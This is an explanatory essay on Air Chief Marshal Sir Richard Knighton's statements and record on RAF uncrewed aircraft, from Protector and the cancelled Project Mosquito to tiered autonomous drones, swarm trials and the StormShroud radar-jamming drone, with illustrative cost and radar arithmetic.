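# Sir Richard Knighton on RAF uncrewed aircraft, drone swarms and collaborative combat aircraft

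## Who Knighton is and the problem he wanted uncrewed aircraft to solve

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton is a British engineer and air force officer. He headed the Royal Air Force (RAF) as Chief of the Air Staff from June 2023 to August 2025, and since September 2025 he has been Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the UK's armed forces. While he ran the RAF he spoke often about uncrewed aircraft, from large remotely piloted ones to small jamming drones and autonomous aircraft meant to fly with fighter jets. He argued that the RAF could no longer count on flying where it liked, and that crewed jets alone would not give it enough combat mass, meaning enough useful aircraft and weapons to keep fighting despite losses.

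### Career and powers

Knighton joined the RAF in 1988 as a university cadet and studied engineering at Cambridge. According to his official biography, *Chief of the Defence Staff*, he spent his early career working on Nimrod patrol aircraft and on Tornado and Harrier jets. Forces News' *Air Marshal Sir Richard Knighton* noted on his appointment that he would be the first non-pilot to lead the RAF since its foundation in 1918.

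From 2017 Knighton held several posts that dealt with what the armed forces should buy. In one of them, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Air Marshal Richard Knighton CB FREng*, he ran the "balance of investment" process and set the overall defence programme, which meant weighing spending on ships, armoured vehicles and aircraft against each other. So by the time he led the RAF, he knew how equipment plans are made and cut.

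The Chief of the Air Staff plans and delivers the RAF's operations, people and capability, and answers to the Defence Secretary for its fighting effectiveness, but he does not decide how much money is available. When Knighton took over, the RAF and the other commands managed their own equipment programmes within budgets delegated by the ministry, according to the National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2023–2033* (2023). Some large projects were not delegated in this way. In February 2024, Knighton told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the ministry's head office still held the budget for GCAP, the planned crewed fighter, and would pass it to the RAF over the next year or two (*Oral evidence*, 2024). The procurement minister answered the MPs' questions about Treasury funding.

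Money was also short. The National Audit Office reported that the ten-year equipment plan was forecast to cost £16.9 billion more than its budget, and the ministry accepted that it could not afford the plan.

In April 2025 the government announced in UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025) that a new National Armaments Director would hold the investment budget and that the Chief of the Defence Staff would command the service chiefs for the first time. Knighton's last months at the RAF fell during 2025–26, which the government treated as a year of transition. Air Marshal Harv Smyth succeeded him as head of the RAF in August 2025, and on 2 September Knighton replaced Admiral Sir Tony Radakin in the strengthened post of Chief of the Defence Staff.

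Even that post did not give him control of the budget. In June 2026, *UK military chief signals cuts incoming in defence plan* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the UK appeared set to cut equipment orders once ministers settled funding for the overdue Defence Investment Plan, which came out that summer. When Knighton promised as head of the RAF that an aircraft would enter service, he spoke for the organisation that would run the project, but not for the people who would fund it.

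### Fighting for control of the air

Knighton gave his fullest account of the military problem in a speech on 11 November 2024 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London (Royal Air Force, *CAS Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech*, 2024). He said that throughout his career the West had largely enjoyed air supremacy, "at least above about ten thousand feet". He expected that this would end and that the RAF would have to fight for control of the air.

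Air supremacy means that an opponent cannot effectively interfere with one's aircraft. Air superiority is weaker: the opponent can interfere, but not enough to stop operations. Control of the air is the general term, and the Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024) defines it as freedom to use a volume of airspace for a given period while, if necessary, denying it to an opponent. It can therefore be local and brief. The height Knighton mentioned mattered because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had guns and shoulder-fired missiles that threatened low-flying aircraft, but very little that reached higher.

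In the same lecture, he also concluded that the RAF should expect to do more things at once and for longer, because wars usually outlast the plans made for them. It had to deter a war as well as prepare to win one. It also had to adapt faster, because people he had met in Ukraine told him that a counter to a new device could appear within three weeks. The length of a war affects how many aircraft the RAF needs, since a force that cannot replace its losses shrinks as it fights.

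His main example was Ukraine, which he called a stark reminder of what war becomes when neither side can gain effective control of the air. In *Royal Air Force Insights*, a Mitchell Institute podcast interview from April 2024, he compared the result to the attritional battles of the First World War. If neither air force can operate freely over the other side's territory, the armies have to wear each other down on the ground.

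The lesson he wanted his listeners to draw from Ukraine is less clear, because two of his statements seem to conflict. In the podcast he called the war "the kind of conflict that we need to be ready to fight". But in July 2025, in *Chief of the Air Staff speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference 2025* (Knighton, 2025), he told his audience not to imagine that the West would fight that way in the future. He called it "a 19th Century war, fought with 20th Century tactics and 21st Century weapons".

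The context removes most of the inconsistency. In the podcast he immediately added that this attritional battle was one "we don't want to get into", and that control of the air was the way to avoid it. He took Ukraine as a measure of how dangerous the enemy would be and how fast things would change, not as a model for tactics. Still, the 2024 phrase is loose, and quoted alone it could make him seem to advocate fighting a war like Ukraine's with Ukraine's methods.

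Heather Penney, the podcast's host, said some Americans see mutual denial, in which small drones and similar weapons keep both air forces out, as a valid way to fight. She and Knighton both disagreed. But two large armed forces failed to win control of the air in more than three years, which may mean modern defences have become too strong. Knighton partly answered this in his July 2025 speech, where he blamed Russia's failure on the way it fights. He said its air force exists mainly to support the army, its services acted separately in the first days, and they often hit or jammed their own side. On that account, a better organised attacker could succeed where Russia failed, and he pointed to that year's operations in Iran as an example.

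That answer is somewhat convincing, though Iran's defences were probably a much easier test than Russia's would be. Knighton acknowledged in the same speech that Russia was learning, and King's College London's *RAF needs to adapt as world becomes more unstable* (2023) reports his warning in November 2023 that the Russian air force was still intact.

### How missiles and radars close the sky

Soldiers call the problem anti-access and area denial, or A2AD. An air defence system starts with search radars, which find an aircraft at long range and pass its position to a missile battery. A more precise radar then tracks the aircraft and helps guide a missile to it. The biggest missiles can threaten high-flying aircraft over a very wide area.

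A pilot can try to hide from radar by flying low, because radar travels in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath it. A ground radar can detect an aircraft out to roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft in metres. With an antenna 16 metres up, an aircraft at 10,000 metres comes into view at about 430 kilometres. An aircraft at 100 metres stays hidden until it is less than 60 kilometres away, a distance a fast jet covers in about four minutes.

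Flying low also has dangers, because it brings the aircraft within reach of short-range missiles, shoulder-fired missiles and guns. Enemy fighters can cover the gaps, and in the Trenchard lecture Knighton pointed to Chinese and Russian stealth fighters and to long-range air-to-air missiles such as the Chinese PL-15. Batteries also move, and their crews switch radars off to avoid being found, so an attacker cannot work through a list of fixed targets. Opening a path through these defences is called suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD). It includes jamming and deception as well as bombing, and usually means sending something within range of the missiles.

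Knighton illustrated the losses with Tom Clancy's novel *Red Storm Rising*, in which NATO sends its best aircraft through a dense belt of Soviet missiles and loses more than a dozen on the first mission. He told the July 2025 conference that NATO's air forces had the mass to cope with such losses in the 1980s. His point was that today even brilliant air forces would need help from space, cyber, land and sea forces to do the same job.

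Steady losses leave a small air force short of aircraft sooner than a large one. If an air force loses 2 per cent of its aircraft in every round of missions and replaces none, the share left after n rounds is 0.98ⁿ, or 82 per cent after ten rounds and 55 per cent after thirty. After thirty rounds, a fleet of 500 would still have about 270 aircraft. A fleet of 100 would have about 55, and would need enough of them in working order to attack, defend its bases and train new crews. The RAF could not expect replacements in time. Knighton said at King's College in 2023 that the aircraft it had then were the ones it would have to fight with for the next 10 to 15 years.

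The RAF's 2024 strategy, which another officer signed, adds that as the service keeps improving its best aircraft so that they survive, they become more expensive and slower to acquire, so commanders become less willing to risk them.

Removing the pilot does not solve this by itself. Knighton was asked in the podcast about the MQ-9, a large armed drone that the RAF flew as Reaper and was replacing with Protector. He called the fleet the RAF's most lethal but said it was "not going to be the platform of choice in a high end fight". He added that Turkish-made drones had worked very well in Ukraine for a few days, until their weaknesses became obvious. He had higher hopes for autonomous aircraft, which he thought could make the force more lethal, help it survive and ease its shortage of mass.

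### Remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

People use "drone" for almost anything that flies without a crew, but the differences between these aircraft matter for understanding what Knighton promised. The lexicon at the back of the Royal Air Force strategy distinguishes the main terms.

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft, such as Reaper, works from a ground station and is trained and certified to the same standard as the pilot of a crewed aircraft. This keeps the pilot out of danger, but buying more of these aircraft still means training more people.

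An automated system follows fixed rules to a predictable result, as when an aircraft loses its radio link and flies a stored route home. An autonomous system has a goal and some limits, and chooses its own course of action, which may be hard to predict. An autonomous aircraft told to search an area but stay out of one corner will work out a new route when an unexpected radar comes on. The lexicon also distinguishes degrees of autonomy. At the lower end, an operator chooses and supervises the actions, while a fully autonomous system would decide everything in all conditions without human supervision.

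An autonomous collaborative platform (ACP) is an uncrewed vehicle that behaves autonomously and can work together with other aircraft or forces. StormShroud, a jamming drone, was the RAF's first. The definition sets no size or price and does not require a crewed partner, so it covers disposable drones as well as aircraft whose loss would seriously hurt the RAF. The word "autonomous" partly describes an ambition. According to a footnote in the strategy, the technology cannot yet remove people from the whole system, and remote operators are expected to command several aircraft each.

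Collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is the American term. Knighton told his Trenchard audience that it was simply what the US called ACPs, but that is only partly true. The US Air Force's YFQ-42A is a jet designed to fly with fighters, while StormShroud, an ACP, is a much smaller aircraft that troops can launch from the ground. The RAF can therefore have an ACP in service without having anything an American would recognise as a CCA. By 2026 the UK was also using CCA in the narrower sense, for autonomous jets that accompany crewed fighters.

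"Loyal wingman" is a still narrower term for an autonomous aircraft paired with a crewed one and under its command. Boeing's MQ-28, developed in Australia, was originally called the Loyal Wingman. The RAF lexicon lists the term as outdated and classes such aircraft among its larger ACPs.

### How far his words can be trusted

Knighton's record as head of the RAF consists mostly of speeches, along with evidence to Parliament, interviews and press statements. Some of these show what he thought more reliably than others.

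Knighton's speeches give his arguments at length and in order, but a service chief also speaks in an official capacity, so a single polished sentence may well be departmental language. At a London arms fair in September 2023, he referred to "the DSEI line to take" on integration before giving his own view (Knighton, 2023, *Chief of the Air Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton DSEI Keynote 2023*). He also admitted that data architecture was at the edge of his knowledge, which a press office would be unlikely to write for him. An argument he repeated for two years to different audiences, such as the need to fight for control of the air, is much safer to treat as his own. He made that argument in the speeches, the podcast and a public conversation with the broadcaster Caroline Wyatt, which King's College London reported in *We're in a much more volatile and dangerous period* (2024).

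His unscripted answers are most revealing when they cut against the RAF's interest. He said without being pressed that the MQ-9 would do badly in a major war, even though the RAF was then buying the next version of it. But the podcast's hosts were friendly and shared his faith in air power, so they rarely tested him. The RAF's own media reservists produced a second interview, *InsideAIR Podcast Episode 94*, so it is closer to a speech than to a tough interview.

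Members of Parliament could press him harder, but in February 2024 he sat beside the minister, whose policy he was there to support. That session is a good source for facts, such as who held the GCAP budget, but is unlikely to reveal any private disagreement with the government. He also gave evidence twice outside his time in charge, in February 2023 as deputy to his predecessor and in January 2026 as Chief of the Defence Staff.

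Press statements are the weakest evidence of Knighton's views. The RAF's announcement of his successor, *Air Marshal Harv Smyth Appointed New Chief Of The Air Staff*, quoted Knighton as "absolutely delighted" and certain that the service would go "from strength to strength". He may have been sincere, but almost any outgoing chief would have said the same.

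## Why he put cheap disposable drones ahead of larger ones

Knighton inherited the order for Reaper's replacement, Protector RG1. It is the RAF's version of the MQ-9B, which the American company General Atomics builds. Its crew can watch an area, send video and other intelligence to forces elsewhere, and attack what they find. The RAF says it can fly for more than 30 hours and reach 40,000 feet.

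### What Protector can and cannot do

Protector will carry up to six Brimstone missiles as well as Paveway IV guided bombs, while Reaper usually flew with up to four Hellfire missiles in British service, according to The Aviationist's *Royal Air Force Protector RG1 Completes Further Flight Testing* (2025).

The more important difference between Protector and Reaper is where they can fly. Air traffic controllers can mix aircraft safely only if each one meets known standards, so a drone without a certificate usually has to stay in airspace closed to other aircraft. Reaper could not routinely use civil airspace and reached its operations by restricted routes or other means (sUAS News, *RAF Protector Makes First European Transit*, 2026). Protector was the first aircraft of its class to receive a Military Type Certificate from the UK's Military Aviation Authority (Greet, *Protector RG1 Completes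 UK Weapons Qualification Testing*, 2026). It can therefore share airspace with crewed aircraft and take off from RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire. In June 2026 one flew from there to Cyprus through French, Italian, Maltese and Greek airspace.

In the April 2024 Mitchell Institute podcast, Knighton described the MQ-9B as already certified and able to cross controlled airspace "without any difficulties at all", but the British certificate did not come until 2025, and the first flight across Europe came a year later.

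Certification does not protect the aircraft from missiles, though. It flew just over 2,000 nautical miles to Cyprus in about 13.5 hours, averaging roughly 275 kilometres an hour. At 40,000 feet, it would come into a ground radar's view about 470 kilometres away. Flying straight towards the radar at that speed, it would be in view for more than an hour and a half.

This is why Knighton could call the MQ-9 fleet the RAF's most lethal and still say that he would not choose it for a high-end fight. He told the podcast that it had flown over 160,000 hours in the past decade and released more than 1,500 weapons. (The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published a few weeks earlier, gives 145,000 operational hours. Knighton may have been counting training flights too.) On his figures, the fleet released about one weapon for every 107 hours of flight. It spent nearly all its time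 watching, which it could do because its enemies had little that could reach it.

As evidence that this would not last, Knighton cited the brief success of Turkish-made drones in Ukraine. The comparison seems fair, because the best known of them, the Bayraktar TB2, is like Protector a slow propeller aircraft that a crew flies remotely at medium height. Similar losses would be worse for the RAF, because Protector is larger and more expensive and the RAF ordered only 16, so losing four would mean losing a quarter of them. Knighton still saw an important part for the MQ-9B in dealing with threats around the world, but only where the RAF did not have to fight its way in.

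### Protector's late start

Even for those easier missions, Protector arrived late. When it entered service in June 2025, Knighton told the Royal Air Force that he was "delighted" with this milestone "on its journey to conducting operations". The aircraft was not yet ready for operations. In March, the ministry had told MPs that it expected to declare initial operating capability, the point at which a first usable force is ready, during 2025. It missed that date, according to UK Defence Journal.

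In January 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026) that Protector had not reached the milestone, although it was already flying on operations. In February he refused to publish the criteria, on security grounds. In May the Royal Air Force (2026) said in response to a freedom of information request that it was reviewing the milestones and would set a new date after the Defence Investment Plan. The plan then added work by directing the RAF to bring forward a maritime role for the aircraft. In September UK Defence Journal reported that ministers expected revised milestones by December 2026.

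Protector had been on operations since November 2025, before it was officially ready, and Paveway IV bombs had been available to its crews since March 2026, as Allison reported from ministers' answers. Reaper, which it replaced and which had been the RAF's most lethal fleet, had retired by October 2025. Protector therefore seems to have spent its first four months on operations without bombs, when Reaper was no longer in service. General Atomics finished the qualification tests for both Paveway IV and Brimstone in June. In September, a fault in the data attached to Protector's video, which can include the camera's location and the time of filming, had still not been fixed.

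In the autumn Protector flew its first operational missions in UK airspace, spending more than ten hours over the English Channel while the Royal Navy tracked Russian warships (Chapman, 2026, *Royal Navy tracks Russian warships as RAF Protector marks debut*). By November the RAF had nine of its 16 Protectors and expected the last in 2027 (Shephard, *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape*). Knighton thought the aircraft was good for work like watching ships in the Channel.

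### The end of Mosquito

The RAF had already tried to develop an uncrewed aircraft for more dangerous places. Project Mosquito was meant to produce a flying demonstrator for a drone that could accompany F-35 and Typhoon fighters. It began in early 2021 with a £30 million contract for Spirit AeroSystems in Belfast, according to Airforce Technology, and the team planned a first flight by the end of 2023.

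The RAF stopped Project Mosquito in June 2022 at the critical design review, which is normally the last big check on a design before a company builds the aircraft (AIN, *RAF Will Offer New Contracts For Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, 2022). The UK government's *Royal Air Force Rapid Capabilities Office announce review of Project Mosquito* described the decision as a joint one by the RAF and its industrial partners. In a statement that Jennings (2022) quoted, the ministry explained that analysis and experiments by the RAF and the government's defence laboratory suggested that smaller, cheaper aircraft would give better value.

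Knighton did not yet lead the RAF when it stopped Mosquito, but he had to defend the decision after Richard Drax, a Conservative MP, raised it on 21 February 2024. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Future Aviation Capabilities* (2024), he called Mosquito "a really good example of investment in innovation and learning". He said the RAF had stopped because it had learned as much as it needed to and had to think about the next phase.

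Knighton's description is generous for a demonstrator that never flew. It was sensible to stop at the design review, since building and testing the aircraft would have cost much more. But the RAF could not learn from a drawing how an aircraft behaves beside a Typhoon, or what it really costs to build, and Knighton did not tell the MPs what the lessons were. The ministry's 2022 explanation is more informative than his. The two are compatible, because a design study could well have taught the RAF that this kind of aircraft would be too expensive for what it did. In a speech a month after the hearing, Knighton said the cancellation had helped the RAF rethink what uncrewed aircraft were for (Neumann, 2024, *UK disposable frontline drones set for 2025 deployment*).

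Airforce Technology was harsher, describing Mosquito as part of Britain's "journey of innovation and abandonment". The criticism has some merit, because when Knighton wanted to give the committee an example of a top-end drone, he had to go back more than 15 years to Taranis, a British stealth demonstrator that never led to an aircraft in service.

### Three tiers

The RAF now sorted its ACPs into three tiers. Knighton explained them to the committee as a matter of cost against capability.

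Tier 1 aircraft are small and "completely disposable", and he did not expect them to come back. He put their price at hundreds of thousands of pounds, which he said was probably several orders of magnitude below that of a crewed aircraft. Tier 2 aircraft are attritable, meaning the RAF would want them back but could tolerate losses. In the podcast he gave the MQ-28 as an example. Tier 3 aircraft are survivable, and the RAF would expect all of them to return. He gave no price for Tier 2 or Tier 3.

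The RAF strategy uses the same three labels but doesn't define them by price alone. A Tier 3 aircraft is one whose loss would significantly affect how the RAF fights, whatever its price. Knighton told MPs that he would expect Tier 2 aircraft "to come back sometimes", whereas in the strategy the RAF expects them to survive the mission but can accept losing some.

Knighton said the RAF's cost-benefit analysis favoured starting with Tier 1. He expected the first aircraft to be small drones with electronic warfare equipment, which would help Typhoons get past air defences or closer to a target. He expected to have a usable one within a year, a promise that led to StormShroud.

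A small aircraft might be enough for this job because the strength of a jamming signal falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 10 kilometres from a radar needs only a hundredth of the power of one 100 kilometres away, so an expendable drone can fly close and carry a weak jammer. It can also act as a decoy, so that the enemy fires an expensive missile at it or switches on a hidden radar.

Knighton did not publish the analysis, so outsiders could not check how much better Tier 1 had scored or against which aircraft. The RAF said in its strategy that high-end uncrewed systems cost about as much in 2024 as more capable crewed aircraft, though it expected their prices to fall. If that was right, the RAF would have got less capability for its money by buying them then, which may help explain why Tier 1 scored better.

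He also left room for larger drones later. In the podcast he said that the RAF might move up into Tier 2 as technology improved and prices fell. The strategy set a firmer goal, for Tier 2 aircraft to form "a critical component" of the combat force by 2030. But it also said that the RAF had not yet defined how much money the whole plan would get, so the 2030 goal, then six years away, was closer to an aspiration than a funded programme.

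### The arithmetic of throwing aircraft away

An illustrative example shows how Knighton's argument works. The numbers are invented and do not come from him or the RAF.

Suppose four jets worth £100 million each attack a defended target, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being lost. The average loss per mission is 4 × £100 million × 0.02, or £8 million. If the RAF first sends four £300,000 drones to jam the radars and none returns, that costs £1.2 million. If the drones cut the risk to each jet to 1 per cent, the average loss of jets falls to £4 million, a net saving of £2.8 million after paying for the drones. The drones would pay for themselves if they reduced the risk to each jet by more than 0.3 percentage points, because £1.2 million is 0.3 per cent of the jets' combined value of £400 million.

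If the RAF replaced them with four £10 million drones that protected the jets equally well and normally came home, the cost would depend on how many were lost. If q is the share lost on each mission, the average cost per mission is £40 million × q. At 10 per cent, that is £4 million, which cancels out the saving. Above 10 per cent, the RAF would lose less money by leaving the drones at home.

However, the larger drones can be cheaper by the same sum if few of them are lost. If 3 per cent of the £10 million drones are lost, they cost £1.2 million per mission, the same as the disposable ones. In general, a reusable drone is cheaper than a disposable one when its loss rate is lower than the disposable drone's price divided by its own, here £300,000 divided by £10 million. The case for Tier 1 therefore depends heavily on how often a Tier 2 aircraft would survive. The disposable drone is much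 cheaper if the larger one only comes back "sometimes", as Knighton told the MPs, but the larger one may be cheaper if it nearly always comes back. The RAF could not have known the survival rate in 2024 because it had not yet bought the aircraft.

The calculation leaves out aircrew lives, mission success and replacement time. Drones that help a Typhoon hit its target could be worth the money even if they save no jets. A fighter that takes years to replace is worth more than its price during a war, especially to an air force as small as the RAF. These factors strengthen the case for sending uncrewed aircraft first, but they do not determine how large those aircraft should be.

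This calculation also leaves out some costs, including development. If developing the cheap drone cost £30 million, the value of the Mosquito contract, the RAF would need about eleven such missions to recover that sum. The drones also save money only when the jets are in serious danger. Against insurgents with no long-range missiles, the risk to a jet may already be well below 0.3 per cent, in which case losing four drones would waste money.

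### Storage, factories and range

Thirty missions like the one above would use up 120 drones, at a cost of £36 million, and save slightly more than one jet on average. That is still a good trade, but the RAF can make it only if it has 120 drones.

In the podcast, Knighton said that the challenge was often "the simple things" rather than the technology: where to store the drones, how to fuel them, who looks after them and how to upgrade them. He also asked how industry could be ready to produce them when a war starts, "because you don't want to hold huge stocks of them".

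He did not say why not, but money and obsolescence are likely reasons. If a counter can appear within weeks, a large stock of jammers may soon be of little use, but a small one would leave the RAF dependent on its factories from the first week. In the strategy, the RAF tried to avoid both problems by planning to keep old drones for as long as practicable and improve them where it could, instead of discarding them at the end of a fixed life as it had with weapons. It also wanted designs that would let technicians update mission data while a drone was still in storage, which helps if new software can beat the countermeasure but not if the drone needs a different antenna.

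The strategy called for a lead company in Britain that could expand its production there, and for several suppliers working on the same requirement, as with Covid-19 vaccines. It also acknowledged that the larger British drone contracts so far had gone to foreign companies. At the hearing where Knighton spoke, James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, told the committee that when the factory was asked for more NLAW anti-tank missiles after Ukraine had used them early in the war, it said the wait would be several years. He proposed using exports to keep production lines running in peacetime. That could work for small drones too, though a disposable jammer that relies on secret information about Russian radars might be harder to sell abroad than a missile.

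Upkeep depends partly on staffing. The RAF planned a small permanent workforce that reservists would enlarge in a crisis. It also warned that, because of how some drones are certified, their operators might have to do all their training in simulators. This would reduce wear on the aircraft, but the restriction results from skipping the kind of approval that lets Protector cross Europe. Knighton told MPs at the same hearing that pilots who do too little live flying may lose skills. Drone operators do not face the physical strain of flying a fast jet, but the people who fuel and launch a drone need practice with a real one.

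Range and payload are harder to fix with better planning. A smaller aircraft has less room for fuel, sensors and weapons, and more of one usually means less of another. In the strategy, the RAF expected to use its drones at much greater range than current operations required, and against more sophisticated defences. Ground crews also have to launch a slow drone well ahead of the jets or much closer to the enemy, because at 300 kilometres an hour it takes an hour to cover what a jet at 900 covers in 20 minutes. Launching it closer puts the crews and their stocks at risk.

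The strategy itself contains the best argument against staying with Tier 1. The RAF's analysts found that small drones could help in several roles, but that some tasks would need a larger Tier 2 aircraft. They also thought the most capable Tier 2 aircraft might be mainly useful for adding combat mass, which Knighton repeatedly said the RAF lacked. He told MPs that Tier 1 drones would "certainly" improve the survivability of the RAF's crewed jets, but only "potentially" their lethality. Jamming drones can help more Typhoons return, but they don't carry the bombs that additional Typhoons would.

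## Drone swarms and StormShroud: what was promised and what was delivered

The RAF had been promising cheap drones to confuse air defences for five years before Knighton described his tiers to MPs. In February 2019 the Defence Secretary, Gavin Williamson, said the RAF would field "swarm squadrons" of networked drones by the end of that year, according to Janes' *UK stands up swarming drones development unit*. A swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that work together towards one objective and share some intelligence, so if the enemy shoots one down, the others can cover for it.

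The RAF missed the deadline. It did not re-form 216 Squadron, the unit meant to bring the swarm into service, until 1 April 2020.

### The swarm trials

In July 2021 Knighton's predecessor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston, told an RAF conference that the service had flown more than 20 very cheap drones together against "threat systems", working with the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and specialist companies. He said that 216 Squadron had proved the value of swarms "beyond doubt", and that he aimed to declare them operational with more than one squadron in little more than a year, FlightGlobal reported.

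A year later he told the same conference that the squadron and the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office had tried five types of drone in 13 experiments over three years. He called the result an "operationally useful and relevant capability", according to Defense News' *Royal Air Force chief says drone swarms ready to crack enemy defenses* (2022).

On 4 March 2024, the procurement minister James Cartlidge told MPs that the squadron had completed no tests or trials since 2020, "either in-house or with industry". It had planned one for June 2023, with a drone called Koios, but the trial did not go ahead because of "competing resource priorities". Jennings (2024) reported that the squadron had also not recommended any drone for the RAF to buy. Twelve days before Cartlidge's statement, Knighton had promised the Defence Committee a usable drone within a year, with Cartlidge sitting beside him.

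Wigston and Cartlidge can both be right, because people outside the squadron ran the flights. In Breaking Defense's *UK drone test squadron fails to register a single test*, the ministry explained that the manufacturers owned the equipment, so they organised and completed the trials. Leonardo, for instance, demonstrated a drone swarm for the RAF in 2020, according to Janes' *RAF to expand swarming drone capabilities*. Cartlidge said that members of the squadron had attended several technical demonstrations as advisers. Wigston's three years of experiments also seem to have begun before the squadron existed.

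So the drones probably did fly in the numbers Wigston gave, but he credited the squadron with work that it had mostly advised on. His 2022 claim that the RAF could provide the capability with its current drones is harder to defend, because the manufacturers owned the equipment in the trials and the squadron had not picked any of it for purchase. The squadron was also hardly large enough to take a swarm to war. The campaign group Drone Wars put its strength in 2022 at four people, and in 2024 The Times counted three full-time staff and four part-time reservists.

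### What Knighton said about swarms

Knighton said very little about swarms. In February 2023, before he led the RAF, he appeared beside Wigston at the House of Commons Defence Committee as deputy commander for capability and people. No MP asked about swarms, and he did not mention them. His most relevant remark was about old missiles that Britain might have given Ukraine. He urged the committee to remember that "kit is not capability", because equipment is of little use without training, support and a supply chain.

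Knighton promised less than Wigston, who made the well-known boasts about RAF swarms. As head of the RAF, Knighton did not mention swarms in his speech at the DSEI arms fair in September 2023. When he described the first ACP to MPs the following February, he spoke of small drones that would jam radars for Typhoons, and did not claim that they would coordinate with one another. He may have avoided the subject out of tact towards Wigston, so his silence does not prove that he thought the programme had failed.

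216 Squadron's job changed to match. In October 2024, Pollard told Parliament in *Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2024) that 744 Naval Air Squadron would take over drone testing for all the services. 216 Squadron was to operate the RAF's first ACP in 2025. Osborne reports in *RAF Readies StormShroud Swarms To Break Adversary Air Defenses* that this aircraft followed more than five years of research into swarming, jamming payloads and networks between drones, so the earlier work was not entirely wasted.

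### How StormShroud protects a jet

StormShroud combines two existing products. The airframe is the AR3, a small propeller drone that Tekever makes in west Wales and Southampton. It weighs at most 25 kilograms, has a wingspan of 3.5 metres and carries up to 4 kilograms. Tekever told FlightGlobal that Ukraine had already flown it for more than 10,000 hours in combat. BriteStorm, a jammer that Leonardo makes in Luton, is fitted inside.

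UK Defence Journal's *Britain's new StormShroud drones to jam enemy radars* describes BriteStorm as a "stand-in jammer", meaning it flies ahead of the crewed aircraft and works close to the radar. Jamming hides a jet's faint echo in noise. The radar's signal travels to the jet and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the jet's distance from the radar, R. The jamming travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the drone's distance from the radar, r. The ratio of echo to jamming strength is therefore proportional to r²/R⁴.

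The radar can pick out the jet once that ratio is high enough. The distance at which this happens, the burn-through range, is proportional to the square root of r. If a radar can detect a jet 150 kilometres away with a jammer 100 kilometres from the radar, moving the jammer to 10 kilometres from the radar cuts the detection range to about 47 kilometres.

This assumes the drone stays in the radar's main beam, roughly in line with the jet, and the radar does not switch to a frequency the drone isn't jamming. Neither is easy to guarantee. Dstl says StormShroud deceives radars as well as disrupting them. Deception usually means sending back false echoes, so the radar's crew see aircraft in the wrong place or aircraft that don't exist.

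Getting the drone close enough is difficult because it is slow. The RAF gives its cruising speed as 46 knots, or about 85 kilometres an hour, and its maximum altitude as 12,000 feet. At that speed it needs about 70 minutes to fly 100 kilometres, and a 46-knot headwind would stop it moving forward. But Tekever says an AR3 launched by catapult, as the RAF's are, can fly for up to 16 hours, so a crew could send it out early and have it waiting when the jets arrive.

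StormShroud needs no runway because it descends by parachute and lands on an airbag. 216 Squadron operates it with the RAF Regiment, the service's ground combat force, and trains its people to work in small teams under threat. In July 2025 Knighton suggested that land forces might launch it as part of a joint attack on air defences.

### How autonomous it is

When StormShroud entered service, FlightGlobal reported that it would be able to swarm autonomously, with some help from artificial intelligence. That August a member of Parliament asked how it functioned autonomously as an ACP. In September Pollard replied that it did not currently function autonomously with other ACPs, because it was the first and there were no others.

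The answer is odd, because several StormShrouds could in principle collaborate. They came closer to this in December 2025, when the RAF flew more than one together in an exercise on Salisbury Plain. In *StormShroud Takes Flight*, the RAF praised their "seamless coordination", but it did not say whether the drones divided the work themselves or operators on the ground did it for them. They would be a swarm only if they did it themselves. The RAF also said that work on "advanced autonomy" had begun by 2026, which suggests that the drones it was already flying did not have it.

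So the RAF has shown that it can fly several jamming drones together. Swarming remained a plan, seven years after Williamson's promise.

### Was it on time?

Knighton gave several deadlines. On 21 February 2024 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that he expected "a usable operational capability within a year". When the Royal Air Force published its ACP strategy a few weeks later, he again said "within the next year". On 27 March, however, he told a conference that the RAF would field a disposable drone by the end of 2025, Neumann reported, which gave him nine more months. In his Trenchard lecture that November, he promised a "useable and operationally useful" ACP in service before the financial year ended on 31 March 2025.

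The RAF declared what it called a minimum deployable capability on 1 April 2025, according to FlightGlobal. That was one day after the November deadline, more than five weeks after the February one and nine months before the loosest. Knighton later said his team had delivered StormShroud in April. The public announcement came on 2 May.

This was very quick for a British defence project. The RAF says it delivered only a year after the urgent requirement was endorsed, whereas Protector had still not reached its first operating milestone more than a year after entering service. If the RAF is right, Knighton made his February promise before the ministry had endorsed the requirement. He deserves credit for committing himself in public so early and very nearly meeting the date.

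But he had promised something operationally useful that could work alongside the RAF's jets, and there is much less evidence of that. 216 Squadron did not make its first in-service flight until June 2025, at RAF Spadeadam in Cumbria, and the RAF described it as the start of "intensive development and testing". The squadron returned to Spadeadam in September to refine its tactics, and the exercise with several aircraft came in December. In its account of that first year, the RAF described no mission with a Typhoon or an F-35B, the jets the drone is meant to protect.

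StormShroud had flown before the June flight, since Dstl had already helped to design and analyse trials, and the airframe was well proven in Ukraine. The RAF may also have flown it with jets without saying so, because work on jamming is often secret. Judging by what is public, though, "in service" in April 2025 meant that the RAF had some drones and people it could deploy, but not yet a practised way of using them with the jets. By the distinction Knighton drew in 2023 between equipment and capability, he had delivered the equipment on time but was still building the capability when he left the RAF in August 2025.

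### Numbers, cost and disposability

The first order was for 24 aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. In December 2025 Pollard refused to tell Parliament how many AR3s the ministry had bought since July 2024, citing operational security. Osborne expected stocks to grow as the RAF gained experience.

Neither Dstl nor the RAF gave a unit price when they announced StormShroud, so their announcements do not show whether it met the hundreds of thousands of pounds that Knighton quoted for a Tier 1 aircraft. Dstl estimated that the project would generate £175 million of economic activity over five years, but that figure is not the price of the drones and cannot be used to work out a unit price.

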